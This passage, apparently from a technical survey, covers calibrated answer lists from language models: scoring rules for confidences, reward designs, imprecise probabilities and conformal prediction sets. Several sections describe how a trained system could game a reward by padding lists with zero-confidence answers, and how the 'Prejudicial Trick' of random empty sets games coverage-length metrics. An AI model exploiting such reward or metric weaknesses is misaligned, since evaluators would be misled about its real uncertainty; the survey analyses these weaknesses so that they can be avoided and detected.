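| HotPotQA, first answer correct | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| MBPP, coverage | 0.98 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| MBPP, first answer correct | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

(Their formula for coverage divides by three, but a share can't exceed 1, so the programming figures must be counts.)

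On DDXPlus, a doctor who reads only the top entry would do better with the single-answer model. On HotPotQA, the single-answer model supposedly gave fewer correct answers in three replies than in one, which can't be right if coverage is a count. A safer comparison is the same model prompted for three answers at once, which had a coverage of 0.23.

On MBPP, even the first program was correct far more often, but this gain was over a weak baseline. The model trained on single answers was right 29% of the time, while the untrained model, when prompted for three programs, got the first one right 34% of the time.

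The calibration reward helped most on DDXPlus. Puri and colleagues combined the three confidences into a stated probability that at least one answer was correct, and compared this with how often at least one was correct. On DDXPlus, the reward reduced the error from 0.13 to 0.02, while coverage fell by 0.02. On MBPP, it reduced the error from 0.44 to 0.26.

On HotPotQA it fell only from 0.47 to 0.44. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer. The reward doesn't require this, and a well-calibrated model would leave most of the probability unassigned. The researchers attribute this to a habit from earlier training that the model didn't explore beyond during reinforcement learning. Calibration of the first answer was also worse, with an error of 0.31 compared with 0.13 for the model trained by RLCR on single answers.

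The habit may also be present where the results look good. In two sample replies about patients, the confidences are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. Both sets add up to 1, although at least one of those patients has nine accepted diagnoses, so honestly reported confidences could add up to much more.

### Why the average would reward padding

Averaging the squared error causes no problem while every list has three answers. If the system could choose the length, it could lower the average by adding nonsense answers with a confidence of zero. Each one has a squared error of zero, so it increases the number of entries without increasing the total error.

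For a list of $K$ answers with total squared error $E$, one nonsense entry raises the reward by

$$\frac{E}{K}-\frac{E}{K+1}=\frac{E}{K(K+1)},$$

which is positive unless every confidence was already perfect. Using a sum instead of an average removes the gain. The table compares the expected rewards for honest confidences under the five-answer belief:

| List | Averaged error | Summed error |
|---|---|---|
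| A | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| A and one nonsense answer | 0.280 | 0.160 |
| A and nine nonsense answers | 0.376 | 0.160 |
| A–E | 0.857 | 0.285 |
| A–E and 95 nonsense answers | 0.993 | 0.285 |

If the reward sums over answers instead of averaging, each answer contributes $h_i-(q_i-h_i)^2 = 2q_ih_i-q_i^2$, and the reward becomes the open-list quadratic score. Like the averaged version, it reduces to RLCR for a list of one.

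The averaged version's second weakness is that it gives nearly full credit for each correct answer on a long list, however low the stated confidence, so it rewards unlikely guesses almost as much as a hit rate does. A fixed bonus for including the right answer would cause the same problem. If a list can be any length and the bonus is one point, a one-in-a-thousand guess is again worth 0.001 points on average. Tan and colleagues trace the idea of such a bonus to Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who in 1966 analysed proper scores for a set number of answers with confidences.

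Puri and colleagues fix $K$ in training, so their models can't exploit either weakness.

### Other ways to train honest probabilities

*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) lets the number of answers vary. Its models list every answer they consider possible, with probabilities that sum to 1. On open questions they also list "None of the above", which receives the leftover probability. The models of Puri and colleagues had no such option on HotPotQA.

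Asking for such a distribution improved calibration even without training. On open questions, including a version of HotPotQA without supporting paragraphs, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.277 when it gave one answer with a confidence, 0.186 with two answers, and 0.100 with a full distribution. Removing "None of the above" raised the last figure to 0.126, and raised the error of a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.331 to 0.501.

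Training narrowed the differences but kept the order. After RLCR training, the small model's calibration error on open questions was 0.254 with one answer, 0.153 with two and 0.093 with a distribution, while its accuracy was practically the same in all three cases. However, the reward scores only the probability of the model's top answer. It deducts a point if the probabilities don't sum to 1, but the model can divide the remaining probability among its other candidates in any way. The results therefore support writing out alternatives as a way to judge the top answer, but they don't show that the second and third probabilities are honest.

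Asking a model for a distribution can also lower its accuracy. On difficult mathematics problems, the untrained small model's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because step-by-step calculation rarely leaves several plausible results. Training raised accuracy to 74.0%.

*ConfTuner* (2025) uses ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. The model assigns probabilities to the confidence values it could write, and the training loss is the expected squared error over those values. The paper proves that the loss is smallest when the model always writes the value closest to its real chance of being right. The method applies to confidence in one answer, not to a list.

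*SanSi* (2026) describes a model trained to choose among given options. The training method samples an answer and subtracts the model's stated probability for that answer from the usual reward for correctness, so a confident wrong answer gets a lower reward than a hesitant one. This reward isn't a proper score by itself, because a system that maximized it directly would state probabilities halfway between its beliefs and equal weights, giving A 0.30 instead of 0.40. The method works because it treats the subtracted probability as a constant when calculating each update, which makes the average update follow the Brier score.

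In three runs, this gave calibration errors of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for supervised training. The improvement is small, and accuracy was similar. Antunes and colleagues prefer to apply a proper score directly when the correct answers are known, because that has the same optimum without the random variation from sampling.

All strictly proper scores have the same optimum, but they penalise departures from it differently, which matters because a model in training is never exactly at the optimum. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five of these scores by training the same forecasting model on each. Unusable replies have to be penalised at least as heavily as the worst valid forecast, and because the scores differ in scale, that penalty is −1 for the Brier score and −8 for the logarithmic one. In Tan and colleagues' experiments,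 rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence generally produced less confident models, even though honesty was optimal under all the rewards.

### Beliefs without exact probabilities

Everything so far assumes that the system has one probability for each answer. It may instead have only a range. For example, a system's evidence might support a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 for Canberra, with no reason to prefer any number in that range. Philosophers and statisticians call such probabilities imprecise.

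Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane showed in 2012 that no real-valued score can be strictly proper for imprecise forecasts, which give a range of probabilities. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove a version of this result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, showing that a score that never favours a dishonest report must give every report the same score. They count an honest range as best only if it does at least as well as any other report under every probability in the range.

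The quadratic score for a single answer illustrates the difficulty. A system that precisely believes $p$ and reports it has an expected score of $p^2$, which is 0.36 at 0.6, 0.49 at 0.7 and 0.64 at 0.8. If the system can also report "0.6 to 0.8", and that report receives one score if Canberra is correct and another if it isn't, its expected score is linear in the true probability that Canberra is correct.

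To give a system that holds the range a clear reason to report it, the line must reach at least 0.36 at one end and 0.64 at the other. The line is then at least 0.50 in the middle, so a system that believes exactly 0.7 expects a higher score from claiming the range than the 0.49 it expects from reporting 0.7. Lowering the line to 0.49 in the middle puts it below the curve at one end or the other, and the system with the range loses its clear reason to report it. The same conflict arises under any strictly proper score, because the expected score for honestly reporting a precise probability always curves upwards.

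Singh and colleagues respond by involving the user of the forecast. Before the forecaster reports, the user announces how they might turn a range into a single probability, for example by taking the average or assuming the worst case. If the user announces one fixed rule, the forecaster can replace the range with the single number that leads to the same decision, and the user can't tell the difference. So the user announces only that they will draw the rule at random after seeing the report. For the range above, the rule might be $0.6+0.2\lambda$, with $\lambda$ drawn between 0 and 1. The user then acts on the resulting probability and pays the forecaster a share of what the decision earns. Misstating either end of the range would lead to worse decisions for some values of $\lambda$, so the forecaster does best only by reporting both ends honestly.

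This avoids the theorem by changing the forecaster's goal. A forecaster with no reason to prefer any number between 0.6 and 0.8 now has to use the user's random weights to judge how well it will score. Other researchers accept the limit. Singh and colleagues cite Konek, who argues that the lack of an equivalent score is a feature of imprecision. Konek has developed scores that depend on how much weight a forecaster gives to the best and worst cases. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) use only the worst case, which gives a proper score but not a strictly proper one.

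Because of this limit, the probabilities in an answer list can fail to distinguish between two kinds of doubt. Suppose one system is told that a fair coin decided between A and B, and another is told only that the answer is A or B. Both can assign 0.50 to each answer. Under the quadratic score, this gives the second system a score of exactly 0.50 whichever answer is correct, and any other pair of numbers guarantees less. The two lists are identical, but further research could help only the second system's reader.

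## Conformal prediction sets

Probabilities beside each answer help a reader only if they match how often the system is right, but conformal prediction works even when they don't. The user chooses how often the lists must contain the correct answer, and a program uses past questions to work out how long the lists must be. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. It needs a system that gives every possible answer a probability, and some questions with known answers that the system did not see in training.

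### From past questions to a threshold

Suppose the target is 90% and there are 99 of these calibration questions. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the system on each calibration question and record the probability it gives to the correct answer.
2. Subtract that probability from 1. The resulting score is high when the system considered the correct answer unlikely.
3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th.
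4. On a new question, list every answer for which 1 minus its probability is no greater than that value.

If the 90th score is 0.88, every answer with a probability of at least 0.12 goes on the list. For the five-answer belief used earlier (0.40, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05), the list is A, B and C. If the system gives one answer a probability of 0.93 on another question, the other answers share the remaining 0.07, so the list has a single entry.

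With $n$ calibration questions and an accepted error rate of $\alpha$, the program takes the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and the guarantee is

$$\Pr(\text{the list contains the correct answer}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Drawing them all at random from the same pool ensures this. The score of the new question's correct answer is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The correct answer is on the list if its score ranks in the first 90, which has a probability of 90/100, or possibly higher if there are ties.

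The guarantee holds even when the system's probabilities are inaccurate, because the proof doesn't assume they are accurate. Inaccurate probabilities do make the lists longer. If an overconfident system gave less than 0.01 to the correct answer on ten of the 99 calibration questions, the threshold would fall below 0.01 and the lists would include many unlikely answers, whereas under F1 overconfidence made lists too short.

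The guarantee requires exchangeability, so it doesn't hold if a developer calibrates on trivia and users ask about medicine, or if benchmark designers choose new questions because earlier models got them wrong.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration questions. For a given set of 99 questions, the long-run coverage (the share of lists that contain the correct answer) typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. With 1,000 questions, coverage is usually between 88% and 92%, so Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about that many. With fewer than nine, the procedure can meet a 90% target only by listing every possible answer.

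### Why a long list need not be padding

Unlike the hit rate, which always rewards another guess, conformal prediction fixes the coverage in advance, and users prefer the method that reaches it with the shortest lists. A list of three answers can therefore be the shortest list that gives users the coverage they asked for.

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) prove in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* that, if the probabilities are correct, threshold sets have the shortest average length of any lists with the same coverage. Each answer adds one item to a list and its own probability to the coverage. Pooling the answers to all the questions and taking the most probable ones until coverage reaches 90% therefore uses the fewest answers.

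A threshold of 0.12 gives the same lists as a penalty of 0.12 per answer. Instead of setting the penalty directly, the user chooses a coverage level, and the data determine the penalty. Sadinle and colleagues consider this an advantage over scores like del Coz and colleagues' F-measures, whose weights are hard for practitioners to choose. But a 90% coverage target can be just as arbitrary. The clinic that runs a test for every listed diagnosis knows what each extra answer costs but has no particular coverage level in mind.

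Threshold sets can also be empty. If ten answers each have a probability of 0.10, none reaches a threshold of 0.12. Sadinle and colleagues offer two remedies. The first adds the system's best guess to every empty set, which makes the average set larger than the smallest possible average by at most the share of questions that had empty sets. The second gradually lowers the thresholds until every question has an answer. They recommend the second when users need to know which questions are ambiguous.

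Conformal lists depend only on the order of the probabilities a system states, so they don't directly reward honest probabilities. If the system squared every probability, the threshold would move from 0.12 to 0.0144 and the lists would stay the same. A system gets short lists by ranking answers well, both within a question and across questions, but a reader who wants to trust the probabilities themselves still needs a proper scoring rule.

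### Average coverage and coverage on each kind of question

A program that ignores the questions can also meet a 90% coverage target. If every question has five possible answers, the program can list all five for a random 90% of questions and none for the rest. Then 90% of its lists contain the correct answer, and the average list has 4.5 answers.

To compare this with more sensible rules, suppose that five of every eight questions are easy, with probabilities of 0.93, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The other three are hard, with the usual five-answer belief. If the system is calibrated, the results are:

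| Rule | Coverage, easy | Coverage, hard | Average coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer above 0.12 | 93% | 85% | 90% | 1.75 |
| Likeliest answers until they total 0.90 | 93% | 95% | 94% | 2.1 |
| Three likeliest answers | 98% | 85% | 93% | 3 |
| All five on a random 90% of questions | 90% | 90% | 90% | 4.5 |

The threshold gives the shortest lists, but its coverage is below 90% on the hard questions, offset by higher coverage on the easy ones. Angelopoulos and Bates say that this is typical and that the method with the shortest lists is not necessarily the best. They describe an alternative, adaptive prediction sets, which works like the second rule but uses calibration questions to choose the total. It tends to give more even coverage but longer lists.

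The imbalance can be much worse. If 95% of a clinic's patients are healthy, a program that always replies "healthy" covers 95% of patients and misses everyone who is ill. Calibrating separately for each correct answer, or for each group of questions, fixes this but requires enough calibration questions in every group. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) used one calibration for both inventions and landmarks. The standard method met its target on average but not in each category, while an adaptive version came close to the target in both.

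No method can guarantee the target for every individual question without further assumptions. For numerical answers, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that such a guarantee makes the average interval infinitely long. For lists, Sadinle and colleagues point out that the guarantee would require listing every possible answer, at least when the inputs vary continuously.

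Evaluators can still check how uneven the coverage is if they group questions by topic or, as Angelopoulos and Bates suggest, by list length. Grouping by length exposes the program that has no information about the answers, because its lists of five always contain the correct answer and its empty lists never do. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides further measures and an open-source package, covmetrics, for computing them.

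### Shortening lists with a coin toss

Random empty lists can also make a real method look better than it is. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two doctors who predict how long patients take to recover. In the past, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells everyone "zero to four years". Bob tells three quarters of his patients "zero to five years" and tells the rest, chosen at random, that they will recover immediately. Both are right for 60% of patients, but Bob's intervals average 3.75 years, compared with four for Alice's.

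The general version, called the Prejudicial Trick, returns nothing with probability $1-p$ and otherwise uses a higher target coverage of $(1-\alpha)/p$. It shortens the average list whenever coverage rises by a larger proportion than length. For example, raising coverage from 60% to 80% increases it by a third, while lengthening the list from four years to five increases its length by only a quarter.

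The trick can't improve on threshold sets built from the right probabilities, since those are already as short as possible. With the five-answer belief, each further answer adds less coverage than the one before. Min and colleagues therefore tested the trick mainly on models they had deliberately biased. On nine image classifiers with a 90% target, it shortened the average list from 301–304 categories to 288–297. Lists this long show how badly biased the classifiers were. The experiment shows that someone could game average length, but it doesn't show that published methods do so.

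Random omissions affect every kind of question equally, so checking coverage by topic doesn't reveal them. In most of Min and colleagues' comparisons on real data, the worst-covered group even did slightly better with the trick. They propose running a method several times on the same question and measuring how much the list length varies. This detects random omissions but would miss a program that always left the same tenth of the questions blank, chosen by a hash of their text. Checking coverage by list length would detect both kinds of omission.

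### Which measures of length reward the true probabilities

Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) analyse ten measures, including average length, in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction*. For each measure, they worked out which ordering of the answers is best when the true probabilities are known. Ordering by the true probabilities is always best under only four of them. Two of these are the average number of answers and the average number of wrong answers, which reward the same thing at a fixed coverage because the second is the first minus the coverage. The other two average the same counts over all possible coverage targets, much as the quadratic score averages over all penalties per answer.

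The other six can reward worse lists. In one of their examples, three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target is 80%. These three policies all reach it:

| Policy | More than one answer | Contains a wrong answer | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always list the two likeliest | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| List all three 60% of the time, otherwise only the likeliest | 60% | 80% | 2.2 |
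| List all three 80% of the time, otherwise nothing | 80% | 80% | 2.4 |

An evaluator who counts the lists with more than one answer will prefer the second policy, because adding a third answer to a list of two doesn't change the count. An evaluator who counts the lists that contain a wrong answer will rate the last two policies equally and prefer both to the first. The last policy repeats the all-or-nothing trick. Vovk and colleagues write that such measures encourage "strategic behaviour" and compare the four better ones to proper scoring rules. They avoid calling the other six improper because some may still prove useful.

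Min and colleagues tried their trick on all ten measures, and seven improved, including average length and the average number of wrong answers. This does not contradict Vovk and colleagues' result, because that result assumes that the true probabilities are known, and these classifiers were biased. The two measures that combine all coverage targets got worse, and for one classifier, one of them rose from 215 to 241 (lower is better). Reporting list lengths at several targets instead of one may therefore make this trick easier to spot.

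### Intervals for numerical answers

When the answer is a number, forecasters give a range instead of a list. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) examines which kinds of interval a score can induce forecasters to report truthfully.

An equal-tailed 90% interval leaves a 5% chance that the correct value is below it and a 5% chance that it is above. The Winkler score rewards forecasters for reporting this one. For an interval from $a$ to $b$ it is

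$$(b-a)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\times\text{distance from the interval to the correct value},$$

and lower is better. Take the year of Brazil's fourth World Cup, 1994, with $\alpha=0.1$. The interval 1990–1998 scores 8. The interval 1995–1998 is narrower but misses by a year, so it scores $3+20=23$. Moving the upper end out by a small amount costs that amount and saves 20 times as much whenever the correct value lies beyond it. It is therefore worth moving until the chance of a higher value falls to one in twenty, which is the required 5%.

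Many users would prefer the shortest interval with a 90% chance of being right, but Brehmer and Gneiting prove that no score makes it the unique best report for a broad range of beliefs. In one of their examples, a forecaster spreads 90% of the probability evenly between 0 and 1 and the rest between 2 and 5, so the shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1. Another spreads the 90% between 0 and 2, so the shortest interval is 0 to 2. If the first forecaster gives the second view even a tiny weight, the shortest interval becomes 0 to 2, because slightly less than 90% now lies below 1. But expected scores change gradually with the weight, so if 0 to 1 scores clearly better at zero weight, it will still score better at a tiny weight, when 0 to 2 should. The question remains open for beliefs that don't rule out any value, such as mixtures of bell curves.

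The Winkler score can also give a padded interval the same expected score as a narrower one when the answer is a whole number. If the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, and the target coverage is 80%, the intervals 1–2 and 0–3 both have an expected score of 3, because the wider interval's extra length equals the expected penalty it avoids.

If the benchmark fixes the interval's width instead, counting hits is enough to make forecasters report the most probable interval of that width. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that essentially no other score does this. Counting hits at a fixed width is the numerical counterpart of top-$k$ accuracy. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies a similar idea to conformal lists by letting the user set a maximum length, which may depend on the question. The method then estimates how often lists within that limit will contain the answer.

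### Lists drawn from a language model

Split conformal prediction checks every possible answer against the threshold, which is impossible when the answer can be any text. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that instead builds the list by sampling replies from the model one at a time. The method discards a reply if its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to one already on the list, and stops once the confidence score for the whole list is high enough.

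Each of these three decisions has its own threshold. Quach and colleagues test combinations of thresholds on calibration questions and keep those that pass a statistical test. The method might guarantee, for example, a 95% chance that the calibration questions lead to thresholds that give at least one acceptable reply on 90% of new questions. This is stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets, but sometimes no combination passes, and the method then has to decline the task or give a trivial reply.

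They applied the method to question answering, summaries and X-ray reports. In their X-ray example, the first two sampled reports describe fluid and congestion that aren't there, so sampling has to continue until the third, which is acceptable.

The guarantee depends on what the grader accepts. A containment check accepts a sampled reply that names five cities if one of them is correct, so the method can return that reply as a list of length one. Counting the list's entries then misses the extra answers.

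More recent methods usually sample a fixed number of replies, group those with the same meaning, and use a conformal threshold to decide which groups to keep. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) bases the threshold on the model's internal representations. These methods can only list answers that appear in the sampled replies, so their coverage can't exceed pass@$k$, where $k$ is the number of replies sampled. If the right answer has a 2% chance of appearing in each reply, it will be absent from all 25 of 25 independent replies 60% of the time.

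Several papers from 2026 build this limit into the guarantee. *MiRD* (2026) separates the two ways to miss. If $z$ is the probability that no acceptable answer was sampled, and $m$ is the probability that the threshold removes every acceptable answer when there was one, the total chance of a miss is

$$z+(1-z)\,m.$$

*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) guarantees coverage only for error rates above a minimum that it estimates from the data.

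Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, trains a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the right answer will be among the model's samples, then calibrates the prediction sets on the questions that pass. If the samples for a share $\rho$ of those questions lack the right answer, coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the right answer) lies between $1-\alpha-\rho$ and $1-\rho$. With a 90% target and $\rho=0.15$, that is between 75% and 85%. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, average coverage was 74% on the selected questions and 65% overall.

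Azizi also tries to distinguish lists that are long because the question is ambiguous from lists that are long because the model doesn't know the answer. "What is the capital of South Africa?", for example, has three correct answers, depending on which branch of government the asker means. The method has the model rewrite the question in several clearer forms and answer each one several times. If the answers differ between forms but agree within each, the question is probably ambiguous and the system should ask what the user means. If they differ within a form, the model probably doesn't know. Making this distinction didn't shorten the lists noticeably compared with using only the first signal, so its main value would be in deciding what the system should do next.

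### What a reader gains from lists of varying length

In the earlier table, always listing three answers took 3 places per question, compared with 1.75 for the threshold. A fixed length also doesn't show which questions are hard for the system, whereas a conformal list with only one entry suggests that the system's confidence is fairly high.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested whether people benefit from such lists. In a preregistered experiment, participants did a difficult classification task with no help, with the model's top $k$ answers, or with a conformal list. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the correct answer equally often, which meant coverage couldn't explain a difference between them. They measured accuracy and speed, but had no firm prediction about speed, since a list can narrow the choice while also giving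 people more to think about. According to the title, the conformal lists improved people's decisions.

Some theory supports treating length as a measure of doubt. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) studies how much conformal lists shrink when a classifier gets more information. Zhang and Bates prove that, apart from calibration and model errors, the reduction lies between two generalised measures of information. Their experiments in 11 classification settings support the theory, although the reduction doesn't always rank pieces of evidence in the same order as Shannon's standard measure.

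A reader can use length in this way only if it varies with the system's uncertainty. Bob's patients who are told they will recover immediately get the shortest possible interval, but it gives them no information about their condition.
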